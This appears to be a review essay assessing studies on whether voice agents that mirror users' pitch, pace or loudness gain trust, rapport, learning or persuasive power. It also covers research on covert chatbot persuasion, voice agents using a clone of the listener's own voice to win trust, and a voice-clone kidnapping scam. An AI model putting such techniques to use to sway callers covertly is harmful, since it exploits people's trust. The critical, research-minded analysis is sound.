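In a University of Washington master's thesis, *Developing a Framework for Metrics and Evaluation*, Ciaglo (2023) tried to reproduce the main findings of Gálvez and colleagues in an online experiment. Participants recorded a few sentences about the weather, heard a synthetic voice reply, and rated how trustworthy it sounded from 1 to 7. The reply's pitch mirrored the participant's, diverged from it, or did not depend on it. Its loudness varied in the same three ways, giving nine combinations.

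Ciaglo discarded 50 of the 77 ratings, mostly because of poor recordings, which left three for each combination. The remaining 27 came from 11 people, one of whom supplied six. Ciaglo concludes that the replication succeeded, because mirroring pitch alone lowered trust, as it had seemed to do in Buenos Aires. But mirroring loudness alone also lowered trust, the opposite of what Gálvez and colleagues found.

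Ciaglo names mirroring both pitch and loudness as the most trustworthy combination, but the data don't support this. The three ratings for that combination average 6.33, the same as the three for a voice that didn't adapt. The mistake seems to come from reading the statistical model's figure of 3.84 for mirroring both on its own. That figure appears to be an interaction term, which has to be added to the separate effects of mirroring pitch (−2.64) and loudness (−1.60), for a total of −0.40, slightly worse than no adaptation. Even with a correct analysis, three ratings per combination would be too few to show much.

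The thesis did use a more recent commercial synthesiser, as did Yu and Levitan. Yu and Levitan had 210 Americans rate 900 short clips of a voice asking questions such as how the listener was feeling. Each clip had a fixed pace, pitch and loudness. Average trust in each style ranged from 2.90 to 4.13 out of 5, and the five least trusted styles were all fast. This suggests that mirroring a hurried caller's pace could make an agent sound less trustworthy because it is fast, even if the similarity itself builds some trust. However, the fast clips averaged around 300 words per minute, about twice the speed of ordinary conversation, and few callers would lead an agent to speak that fast.

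### How much the statistics can support

The choice counts are less precise than they look. In session 1, the 330 choices between a mirroring and a static helper came from only ten players, because the exclusions had removed the other two. The test that Gálvez and colleagues used treats those choices as independent, like 330 coin tosses. But a player who prefers Amanda's face, or had good luck with her early on, will tend to keep choosing her.

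If any two choices by the same player had a correlation of just 0.05, ten players who made 33 choices each would provide about as much information as 330 / (1 + 32 × 0.05) ≈ 127 independent choices. The p-value for session 1 would then rise from 0.013 to about 0.12, so the preference for the static helper would no longer be significant.

Gálvez and colleagues also used regression models, partly because of this problem. Some of these account for differences between players in their general tendency to stay with a helper. In such a model, the result for session 1 is weaker (p < 0.1). But the models don't account for players' tendency to stay with one particular helper, which is the more serious problem here. Each player heard the same helper mirror in all three games, and the two helpers also differed in face, name and basic pitch. Gálvez and colleagues swapped these between players to balance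 them, but the balance may have been poor because each comparison had about a dozen players and many of their games were excluded.

The number of comparisons adds to the uncertainty. In the regressions for single sessions, Gálvez and colleagues estimated 27 effects of hearing more adaptation in a particular speech feature. With their simpler method, two of these effects had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. They report no correction for the number of tests. The pooled analysis has less of this problem because it estimates only four effects, but it uses the same turns in which they had already noticed the pattern for loudness and pitch. They also chose each session's design after seeing the previous results, so the work was exploratory, as they acknowledge in places. The next step would be to write down one prediction in advance and test it on new players.

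The experiments may equally have missed a real effect. Players' voices hardly varied: on at least half of the turns in Buenos Aires, loudness was within 2 percent of the player's baseline, so a mirroring helper was at most about 1.2 decibels louder or quieter than a static one. A worried airline customer at a busy airport would give an agent far more variation to mirror. The helpers also used older synthetic voices that could vary only in average pace, pitch and loudness, and did not mirror pauses, voice quality or the melody of a sentence. Gálvez and colleagues expected newer synthesisers to make it possible to test mirroring of these features. They also note that laboratory experiments on speech need a lot of data and are expensive, and suggest running them online.

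All of these games measured trust in ability. Beňuš and colleagues deliberately limited their study to ability, leaving out honesty and good intentions, and told players that the advisers differed in skill. None of the advisers in these games had anything to gain from misleading players, so players had little reason to care whether they meant well. An airline's customers have more reason to care about that, and according to similarity-attraction theory and accommodation theory, mirroring works largely by making a speaker seem well disposed.

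## Experiments on liking, rapport and learning

Players in the card games had to work out which adviser was better at the game. With a tutor or companion, people also need to enjoy the conversation, and several groups have tested whether mirroring helps. They mostly use questionnaires about rapport, meaning a feeling of connection and mutual attention. Some also measure how engaged people are or how much they learn.

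### Robots that match a learner's pitch

Nichola Lubold and colleagues built robots for students to teach. The student is the one meant to learn, because explaining a problem to someone else makes people notice gaps in their own understanding. The researchers expected students to learn more if they felt close to the robot.

A 2015 study compared three ways of adapting a synthetic voice to a speaker's pitch and had outside listeners rate the results. One method shifted the pitch of each whole sentence so that its average matched the speaker's last turn, which preserved the sentence's melody. Listeners rated this method above the other two, but not significantly above ordinary synthetic speech.

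Lubold, Walker and Pon-Barry, in *Effects of Voice-Adaptation and Social Dialogue*, then tried this method in conversation. Forty-eight undergraduates taught algebra to Quinn, a Lego robot with an iPod for a face. For a third of the students, Quinn talked only about the problems. For another third, it also paid compliments and made small talk in 15 to 20 percent of its replies. For the rest, it added the same compliments and small talk and matched the student's pitch on every turn. The researchers left out five students who had full marks before they started.

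They then built Nico, a Nao robot like those in the card-game pilot. In *Automated Pitch Convergence Improves Learning in a Social, Teachable Robot*, Lubold, Walker and colleagues tested it with 72 pupils, average age 11, who spent half an hour teaching it to solve ratio problems. There were again three groups, but Nico approached the pupil's pitch gradually. It came within 50 hertz of the pupil's average at the start of a problem, within 40 after two exchanges, and matched it exactly after more than eight. With each new problem it returned to its usual 230 hertz and started again, and it never moved more than 75 hertz from that pitch.

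The learning scores for Nico show how much of the possible improvement a pupil made:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A pupil who goes from 40 to 58 percent has a gain of 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.3. If a pupil's score fell, the researchers divided the loss by the earlier score instead.

| Outcome | Neither social talk nor mirroring | Social talk only | Social talk and mirroring |
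|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn: social presence (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.90 | 5.57 |
| Quinn: rapport (1 to 7) | 5.04 | 5.21 | 5.30 |
| Nico: rapport, boys | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Nico: rapport, girls | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Nico: learning gain, boys | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Nico: learning gain, girls | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Social presence is the sense of being with someone, which the Quinn questionnaire measured through questions about attention. Students felt more of it when Quinn matched their pitch than when it only made small talk (p = 0.02). The 2018 paper cites this as evidence that pitch matching increases social presence. But students felt just as much of it with the plain robot, so pitch matching at most offset the loss caused by the small talk. Some students who heard small talk without pitch matching said in interviews that Quinn "didn't really seem to listen". Compliments in an unchanging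 voice may have sounded out of place.

Quinn's pitch matching had no detectable effect on rapport or learning. But more than half of the students got full marks on the final test, which left little room for a difference in learning.

With Nico, pupils who got both social talk and mirroring learned significantly more than those who got neither (p = 0.005). Lubold and colleagues call this the first evidence that an entraining agent can improve learning. But pupils who got only the social talk also learned more than those who got neither, a nearly significant difference (p = 0.06). Only mirroring separated the two groups that heard social talk, and their learning did not differ significantly (p = 0.6). Any advantage from mirroring came from the boys. Girls learned slightly less when Nico mirrored them, although the difference between boys and girls was not significant either.

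Averaged over boys and girls, the gain was about 0.07 higher with mirroring than with social talk alone. The experiment had 23 or 24 pupils in each group, but would have needed more than 100 in each to have a good chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

The results also don't support the idea that pupils learn more because they feel closer to the robot. Pupils reported about the same rapport with every version of Nico, and those who reported more rapport did not learn more. Lubold and colleagues suggest that the scores may have been near the top of the scale for everyone, or that one questionnaire at the end misses how rapport changes during a session. They also suggest that mirroring may help pupils and robot reach a shared understanding of the problem, as interactive alignment would predict. Testing that would require measuring whether the pupils' speech also became more like Nico's,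 which the researchers left for later work.

Many pupils may have heard little mirroring. Eleven-year-olds typically speak at well over 200 hertz, not far from Nico's usual pitch. With a pupil at 240 hertz, the robot would have started within 10 hertz and barely changed its pitch. A pupil at 290 hertz would have heard it rise by 60 hertz over a long problem. If mirroring caused the learning, it should have helped pupils more when their pitch was further from Nico's, and the researchers could check this with their existing recordings.

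Neither experiment included a robot that mirrored pitch without making small talk. Lubold's (2018) dissertation on this series of robots, *Producing Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment in a Robotic Learning Companion to Build Learner Rapport*, concludes that a companion that is both social and entraining can build rapport and increase learning. That conclusion is about the combination, so a company deciding whether to pay for mirroring would need results from the missing fourth group, in which the robot only mirrors pitch.

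### A game for children and two style-matching assistants

Children who play a speech-controlled computer game together coordinate their voices. *An Acoustic Analysis of Child-Child and Child-Robot Interactions*, a study by Disney researchers, found no such coordination between a child and a robot that didn't adjust to the child. In 2017, Sadoughi and colleagues made a robot co-player adapt its pitch and loudness to the child's. Forty children played with the robot both with and without this adaptation, in varied order. Children who began with the adapting robot were more engaged.

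The effect depended on order as well as mirroring, since children did not become more engaged when mirroring was switched on in the second half. Perhaps a child who starts out with a responsive partner keeps treating it as one. If so, a voice agent that mirrored callers only after measuring their speech for several minutes would start too late.

In 2019, Hoegen and colleagues had 30 people talk for 15 to 20 minutes with a Microsoft voice agent that could match both their wording and their prosody. Participants with what linguists call a high-consideration style, who speak more slowly and leave others room to talk, found the agent more trustworthy when it matched them. Those with a high-involvement style, who talk fast and jump in, trusted it about the same either way.

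Matching may have mattered less here than the style it produced. An agent becomes slower and calmer when it matches a considerate speaker, and faster when it matches an involved one. Yu and Levitan found that, across listeners, the least trusted styles of synthetic speech were all fast. If people trust calm voices more, matching would raise trust among considerate users but not among involved ones, which is what Hoegen and colleagues found. An experimenter could test this by giving the calm voice to involved users too.

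In an Apple study from the same year, Metcalf and colleagues had people talk to a digital assistant that was either chatty or brief. People tended to like and trust it more when it was about as chatty as they were. The two versions differed in wording, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of copying a caller's pace.

### Copied head movements

In the best-known experiment on being copied by a machine, in 2005, Bailenson and Yee put 69 students in virtual reality, where a computer-controlled character argued that students should have to carry identity cards on campus. For some students, the character repeated their head movements four seconds later. For the others, it replayed another participant's recorded head movements. Students whose movements were copied agreed more with the character and rated it more favourably, though hardly any noticed the copying.

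Both characters moved like a real person and by similar amounts, but only one was responding to the student, so a livelier or more natural manner can't explain the difference. None of the card-game experiments had such a control.

Later attempts have been less successful. In 2016, Hale and Hamilton reported two experiments with virtual characters that copied people's head and upper-body movements. In the first, with 50 participants, people felt slightly more rapport with characters that copied them. In the second, with 40, copying had no effect on rapport or trust. The second experiment also varied whether the character seemed to belong to the participant's own group, and Hale and Hamilton suggest that such details may easily disrupt a subtle effect. A company can't control most details of its callers' situations, so an effect this fragile would be of little use.

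Noticing the copying seems to reverse the benefit. In follow-up experiments in 2008, Bailenson and colleagues found that people noticed a character's copying more often when it moved as their reflection would than when it copied them in other ways. Those who noticed judged the character less favourably, as the perception-behaviour link would predict. However, the experiments did not randomly assign who noticed, so people who already found the character odd may have watched it more closely and spotted the copying.

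People may also find it harder to detect mirroring of their speaking pace than of their head movements. A nod that is returned four seconds later is fairly distinctive, but someone who speeds up by 10 percent may not know they have done so and is unlikely to recognise the change in another voice. This doesn't mean that mirroring pace has the same effect as mirroring movement.

### Adjustments that fit badly and pauses that fit well

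In *Can you repeat that again?*, Craig, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied accommodation theory to voice assistants by having people imagine a first conversation with an assistant that accommodated them too much or too little. They examined how far people's sense of what was appropriate accounted for their assessment of the assistant. The study covers excessive mirroring, whereas the robot experiments only compared some mirroring with none. But people who imagine an assistant that overdoes it already know what is wrong with it, while a real caller might only find the agent faintly irritating and never work out why.

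Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied adjustments of opinion and tone in text. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either came round to the person's opinion or kept giving both sides, and it was either full of praise or neutral in tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Came round to the person's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
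|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised people, and more authentic when it didn't. People who found it more authentic trusted it more. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one sign of friendliness but suspect a strategy when they see several together. They worry more about the neutral chatbot that agrees, because people may come to trust it more than it deserves.

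The pattern needs confirmation, because the interaction between tone and agreement was only moderately significant (p = 0.033) and people barely distinguished the two tones, rating the praising one 4.97 for friendliness and the neutral one 4.81. If prosody works in a similar way, mirroring would help most when an agent's wording is plain and businesslike, and could do harm when the agent also praises callers' questions. But the two Lubold robots combined mirroring with compliments, and at least the students who taught Quinn did not seem to find the combination insincere.

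An agent can also adapt its timing without copying anyone. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten videos of real or simulated counselling sessions to find out when good listeners pause. Of the 289 instances they counted, about 29 percent were immediate answers to direct questions. Listeners often waited 2 to 3 seconds before asking someone to clarify a vague remark, and sometimes waited as long as 16 seconds after someone poured out their pain. A listener who mirrored a distressed person's rushed speech would tend to reply quickly instead of leaving these pauses.

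The researchers built these rules into a text chatbot. Fifty people discussed a career problem and a relationship problem, half of them with this chatbot and half with one that answered as soon as it could. On the career problem, affective trust, the feeling that the chatbot cared about them, averaged 5.45 out of 7 among people who got the fitting pauses, against 4.73 in the other group (p = 0.024). They also thought the chatbot listened better. Neither difference was significant for the relationship problem, where one might expect sensitive pauses to matter most. Trust in the chatbot's competence didn't differ between the groups on either problem.

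The two chatbots differed in more than their pauses. The adaptive chatbot had extra instructions about how to respond, and its users saw messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly" while they waited, where the other chatbot's users saw "Thinking...". Jiang and colleagues checked that the two chatbots' replies were similar in meaning, but that doesn't rule out an effect of the waiting messages. A delay with a flattering explanation may feel quite different from a bare delay. One of the three questions on affective trust was also directly about whether the pace of the replies felt caring.

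The researchers compared the groups on six measures for each of two problems. With a strict correction for twelve tests, only the differences in perceived interactivity would remain significant, and the researchers measured that with a single question about whether the pace felt interactive. Some participants disliked the pauses because they expected a machine to be quick. On the phone, several seconds of silence might also make a caller think the line had gone dead.

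### Matched personality

Two studies from Georgia Tech use "synchrony" to mean that a user and an agent have similar personalities, specifically that both are extraverted or both introverted, whereas speech scientists use the word to mean rising and falling together. The agents read a text aloud for about five minutes and did not respond to anyone.

In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (February 2026), Hackney, Zangari and colleagues recorded people who had filled in a personality questionnaire. They cloned the voices of four of them, a very extraverted man and woman and a very introverted man and woman. Each of 388 students listened to either the two male or the two female voices reading about job burnout, and rated the personality of each voice. The students could tell which woman was the extravert, but not which man was. The introverted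 man had a southern accent, which may have made him sound more outgoing.

Students also tended to hear the first voice as having a personality like their own. The correlation was 0.124, so a student's own extraversion accounted for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the ratings. The study did not measure whether students liked or trusted the voice.

In the October study, *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) had 146 students rate the same voices. They found no significant correlation between a student's extraversion and how much they liked the first voice they heard (0.120, p = 0.149). The researchers conclude that matching had no general benefit.

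That correlation is a poor test of similarity-attraction, because it combines extraverted and introverted voices. If people like voices that resemble them, extraverts should prefer the extraverted voices and introverts the introverted ones, and the two tendencies would cancel out in the total. Similarity-attraction therefore predicts a positive correlation for the extraverted voices and a negative one for the introverted voices. The correlations were close to zero (−0.021) for the extraverted voices and 0.283 for the introverted ones, so students who were more extraverted tended to like the introverted voices more. This is the reverse of a preference for similarity, but the two correlations do not differ significantly from each other (p ≈ 0.07), so it isn't good evidence that opposites attract either.

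Earlier results on matched personality are also mixed. Hackney and colleagues cite one study in which drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more if its personality matched theirs, and another in which matching a virtual character's extraversion to the user's made no difference in a conversation about mental health. These studies provide little evidence about whether an agent should speed up when its user does, because an introvert can speak quickly and an extravert slowly.

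### Mirroring or a more expressive voice

In the October study, students rated the extraverted woman's voice 3.35 out of 5 for likeability on average, and the introverted woman's 2.79. They also found the extraverted voice livelier. A voice can thus gain more from being expressive than from resembling its listener, but the study used only one speaker of each kind, so students may have preferred the extraverted woman's voice for other reasons.

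Alvarado, Ward and Lameris, in *An Experiment in Prosody and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, tried to measure how much prosody of any kind adds to an agent's speech. People played a cooperative game with four versions of an AI partner, with and without suitable prosody and with and without words. Based on players' ratings of trustworthiness and other qualities, prosody contributed about 25 percent of the value of the partner's speech, although this varied a lot between players. Players found prosody especially important when the partner was warning, instructing or encouraging them.

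In all three cases, good prosody depends on what the partner is saying. A warning has to sound urgent even if the player is relaxed, and perhaps especially then. Mirroring could therefore account for only part of that 25 percent, and an agent that mirrored a relaxed player while warning of danger would lose some of it.

A mirroring voice also varies more than a static one, so users may be responding to the variety. Nico's average pitch could move by up to 75 hertz for pupils in the mirroring group, while the other two groups heard no such changes. Quinn's small talk may have seemed less mechanical because the voice changed, whether or not it moved towards the student's. Neither experiment included a robot whose pitch varied as much but followed somebody else's. Bailenson and Yee's experiment included that kind of control, and copying still helped, but Hale and Hamilton's second experiment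 casts doubt on how often the effect occurs.

The results for rapport agree fairly well. Neither Quinn's nor Nico's pitch matching raised it, and the effect of copied movements on it disappeared in a second experiment. The results for engagement, social presence and learning are more mixed, partly because the researchers compared mirroring with different things. Quinn's mirroring appeared to help when compared with awkward small talk, but not when compared with a plain robot. Nico's appeared to help compared with a plain robot, but adding it to small talk brought no significant improvement.

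An experiment could settle whether a tutoring robot benefits from mirroring a pupil's speech. Each pupil would hear one of three voices, with or without social talk: one that stays the same, one that follows the pupil's voice, or one that replays the changes made for a different pupil. With 100 pupils in each of the six groups, the experiment would need 600, over eight times as many as taught the robot Nico.

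## Evidence on persuasion and compliance by voice

Experiments with mirroring agents have rarely measured whether listeners pay, give or agree, which is mostly what companies, charities and political campaigns want. People can enjoy talking to an agent and still refuse to buy anything from it. Buller and Aune counted how many listeners volunteered, but the speaker who matched the listeners' speaking speed was a person. Most of the other evidence concerns voices that resemble the listener's in some fixed way, or compares speech with text.

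### Voices that resemble the listener's

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices of equal pitch and loudness. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, Kimberly Hyun and colleagues tested whether people are more easily persuaded by a timbre like their own. According to *UC research*, an article from Hyun's university, the University of Cincinnati, they analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Entrepreneurs were more persuasive when they sounded like the investor. The researchers also studied over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They had no recordings of the backers, so they compared each spokesperson's voice with an average voice. Campaigns with more average voices did better. In four experiments with advertisements, people placed more trust in voices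 like their own.

Hyun used a measure from voice recognition. Hyun's 2023 dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, which contains an earlier version of the work, identifies the measure as mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. To calculate them, a program cuts a recording into very short slices and measures how the energy in each slice is spread across low and high frequencies, on a scale that roughly follows human hearing. It then reduces these measurements to a short list of numbers. Two voices with similar lists have a similar timbre. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun said that similar timbre still mattered after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch.

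The television data are weaker than their size suggests. *Shark Tank* usually airs about four pitches an episode, so 14 seasons contain far fewer than 7,000 pitches. The figure probably counts each pitch once for every investor who heard it. If so, the same few investors made all the decisions, and their individual tastes could strongly affect the result. An entrepreneur may also sound like an investor because they grew up in the same place, and the investor may be responding to that shared background. On Kickstarter, an average voice may simply be easier to follow.

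Experiments are better evidence of cause, provided that they randomly assign who hears a similar voice. In five laboratory studies in the dissertation, people were more likely to trust a recommender who sounded like them and to accept the recommendation. This held for both AI and human voices. In the Kickstarter data, the advantage of an average voice was smaller for campaigns that the site's staff had endorsed. People may therefore rely on a voice mainly when they have little other information.

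This is a fixed likeness, not mirroring. Timbre depends largely on the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth, so it changes much less from turn to turn than pace or loudness. A spokesperson in a recorded advertisement also can't adapt to the listener. The findings are relevant to mirroring only if people respond to likeness of any kind, as similarity-attraction suggests.

An experiment could test timbre and pace together by giving each listener an agent with a timbre similar to or different from their own. Half of the agents in each group would follow the listener's pace, and the rest would replay the pace changes made for another listener. If following the listener's pace added nothing, a company would do better to choose a voice for each customer than to make one voice adapt.

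### Agents that speak in the user's own voice

A voice agent mirrors a person most closely when it speaks in a clone of that person's voice. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), Schanke, Burtch and Ray had 1,118 people in the United States and Canada play a game for money with an AI agent. Players first phoned a number and read out a consent statement, which gave the researchers a sample of their voice. Then, on a website, they chose whether to keep a small sum or let the agent decide what they would get.

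The law professor Eyal Zamir describes the stakes in a review for Jotwell, a site about recent legal scholarship. A player could keep $1.25 or give it up. If they gave it up, the agent could either take all the winnings or roll a die, which paid the player nothing on a 1 and $3.50 on any other number. A roll was worth about $2.92 on average, so giving up the $1.25 made sense for anyone who thought the agent was at least 43 percent likely to roll. The agent always rolled, but players didn't know that. The game therefore comes close to measuring trust as Mayer and colleagues define it.

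Before deciding, about half of the players got a message from the agent, usually a promise to roll. It came as text, in a stock male voice, or in a clone of the player's own voice. The regression coefficients and group sizes that Schanke and colleagues report imply these results:

| Message from the agent | Players who trusted it |
|---|---|
| None | 387 of 567 (68.3%) |
| Spoken in a stock voice | 170 of 215 (79.1%) |
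| Written | 90 of 109 (82.6%) |
| Spoken in the player's own voice | 196 of 227 (86.3%) |

Players trusted the cloned voice about 7 percentage points more than the stock voice (p < 0.05). But they did not trust it significantly more than a written message, so cloning may only have made up for an unappealing synthetic voice. The promise itself seems to have mattered more than the voice, since even the stock voice raised trust by 11 points over no message.

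Telling some players that their partner was an AI had no significant effect overall. Trust was highest, at 89.5 percent, among players who were told this and heard their own voice. That group's advantage over the stock voice was no longer statistically significant after Schanke and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

The stock voice was always male, so for women the clone also differed from it in matching their gender. A follow-up with 666 people added voices drawn at random from recordings. Players trusted an agent more when its voice was closer to their own in pitch and three measures of voice quality. But a random voice will often be of the other gender too, which by itself makes a large difference in pitch. Comparing the clone with a stranger's voice of the player's own gender, age and accent would show whether it matters that the voice is one's own.

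*Digital Lyrebirds*, the final version of the study, reports that clones raised trust more when the audio was clearer. The clones in the 2022 version were made from telephone recordings, and Schanke and colleagues call them somewhat rough. Today's clones are better, so they might raise trust more. However, Hyun expects the benefit to reverse at some point because many people cringe at recordings of themselves, though none of the AI voices in Hyun's experiments was an exact copy. Both expectations could be right if the rough clones were well short of that point.

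As Zamir points out, players were told that they were dealing with an AI, but not that it was using their voice. Even if some of them recognised it, the game can't show how they would have reacted to an explanation. The agent also delivered a single recorded message and never heard the player speak during the game, so it couldn't mirror how they spoke. For an airline, the findings apply only to the opening of a call, when customers may give an agent slightly more benefit of the doubt if it sounds like them from its first sentence.

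### What a voice adds to the words

Schanke and colleagues' written message did at least as well as the stock voice. Michelle Cohn and colleagues compared speech and text more directly in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment with 2,165 Americans. Participants clicked on 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same written answers, and half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

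People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate (p < 0.001) and the system as more humanlike. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, consider its answers less risky to rely on, or become less likely to check them elsewhere. A voice can therefore make answers seem more accurate without making people more willing to rely on them. The increase in perceived accuracy was larger for health than for medication or careers. Participants in the speech group received every answer in two forms, so repetition or closer attention may also have contributed.

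A survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen and colleagues seems to show a stronger effect on caution. According to the University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (October 2026), people who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed using it more, and those who enjoyed it more perceived less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Chen argues that enjoyment makes people forget about the risk. But people who worry less about security may enjoy their assistants more, and a survey can't show which came first. The study also treats voice as one of several humanlike qualities, along with appearance and personality, so it doesn't isolate prosody.

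In the largest experiment on persuasion by live AI voices, *The Sound of Persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2026), AI agents phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions but were randomly assigned a male or female voice. Male and female voices were equally persuasive on average. Female voices did worse when they argued for positions that conflict with stereotypes about women, while male voices showed no such drop. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that results depended on the topic and on the characteristics of the person called.

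Male and female voices differ in pitch far more than any card-game helper's voice could change by mirroring. If that larger difference has no effect on average, small changes in pitch probably don't do much by themselves. Similarity could still matter, because if men were more persuaded by male voices and women by female ones, the two effects would cancel out in the average. To check, researchers would have to compare calls in which the voice and the listener had the same gender with calls in which they didn't. That would test a fixed similarity rather than the effect of a voice adapting to the listener.

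Speakers can certainly persuade people by changing how they talk. Van Zant and Berger (2019) found in four experiments that speakers who deliberately adjusted features such as pitch and volume to be persuasive had some success. Other research shows how much the effect depends on the details:

- Across six studies with 3,958 people, Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, found that faster speech made speakers seem more confident and got listeners to think more about the message, but only up to a turning point.
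- A falling pitch signals confidence, but it made speakers more persuasive only in some circumstances, as Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, report from three experiments.
- In *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* (2026), an online experiment with 580 people, livelier intonation made a voice assistant more appealing only if it spoke fast. People who found it more appealing also trusted it more.

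These speakers tried to sound confident or lively regardless of how the listener sounded, whereas mirroring would sometimes make a speaker sound less so. An airline's agent that speeds up for a hurried customer may become more persuasive because fast speech sounds confident. If it slows down for a hesitant customer, it may lose that advantage when the customer wants reassurance. A fair test would also give the fast voice to slow talkers, as with the calm voices in Hoegen and colleagues' experiment.

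### How much room argument leaves for prosody

AI persuades people very well through text alone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change others' opinions on British policy questions, in 18,978 typed conversations across four experiments. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

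The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They also tested a restricted AI that had to write messages about as short and slow as a debater's:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
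| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The conversations had no prosody, so it can't explain the other 11 percent. Both percentages describe differences between groups, not between individual listeners.

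Rapport seems to have mattered less than information. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or attentive questions than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, but they were no more persuasive in those conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite large studies which found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and that careful, nonjudgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. The listening result is discouraging for mirroring if mirroring works by making people feel heard, although listening well is different from matching someone's pace.

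A spoken conversation would limit the AI's main advantage, which is the amount of information it can give. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, saying 294 words takes almost two minutes, and few callers would put up with that on every turn. A voice agent would have to keep its replies closer to the length at which AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its human opponents would also be able to say more, because people talk much faster than they type. With a smaller gap in information, the manner of speaking might affect the outcome more.

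Pace also affects how much an agent can say. An agent that talks for five minutes of a call says 750 words at 150 words a minute and 900 at 180. The faster agent could be more persuasive simply because it makes more claims. To measure the effect of matching someone's pace, researchers should keep the number of words constant, even if some calls end sooner.

People in Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. These conversations were also in writing, so the fundraisers couldn't use their voices as they normally do. The gap might be narrower by telephone, or an AI voice might work just as well.

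Making an agent seem more trustworthy doesn't necessarily increase donations. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people discussed a charity with one of eight agents that differed in their wording. People found the pessimistic agents less competent and less trustworthy, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. Style had no significant overall effect on donations, so this difference may be due to chance. But people who trusted their agent more also donated more. A company that saw only this correlation might wrongly conclude that a more trustworthy style would increase donations.

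Listeners may never notice mirroring, but a subtle influence can also be a weak one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants received a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The chatbot presumably communicated in writing. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

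The comparison slightly disadvantages covert methods, because the hidden arguments could be made only when the subject came up, while the open conversations were entirely about it. An agent, by contrast, can mirror its user in every sentence, whatever the subject. Still, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, where people have to sit through the persuasion, probably overstate the political danger. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world.

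Effects on opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters less to a seller than to a political campaign, because a customer can buy travel insurance during the call, before she has time to doubt the agent's arguments.

Even a very small effect of prosody could be valuable to a company. If 10 percent of an airline's callers bought insurance from an agent that does not mirror them and 11 percent bought it from one that does, the airline would sell a tenth more policies by using the mirroring agent. An experiment would need about 15,000 callers in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Most laboratories cannot recruit that many, but a large call centre can, so companies may find out whether mirroring increases sales before independent researchers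 do.

The effect is most likely to be noticeable where callers have little other information. A customer who hears "Would you like to add insurance for $19?" has almost nothing to judge besides the voice, unlike a voter who hears a dozen facts about a policy. Hyun's result on staff endorsements suggests that voice matters more when people have so little information. Nobody appears to have tested this with an agent that mirrors the customer.

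### Fraud by cloned voice

Scammers have made money from AI voices. Nautilus describes how a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, and claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, who was actually at work. He played a short recording of what sounded like her daughter's panicked voice, and Del Mastro wired him $5,400. Scammers can clone a voice from only a few seconds of speech, which they can record by placing a spam call.

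The case shows impersonation without adaptation. A man did the talking, and the cloned voice was a recording that would have sounded the same whatever Del Mastro said. It persuaded her by sounding like someone she loved rather than like herself. Mirroring could even have made the deception less convincing, since a daughter who suddenly spoke like her mother might have seemed less like herself.

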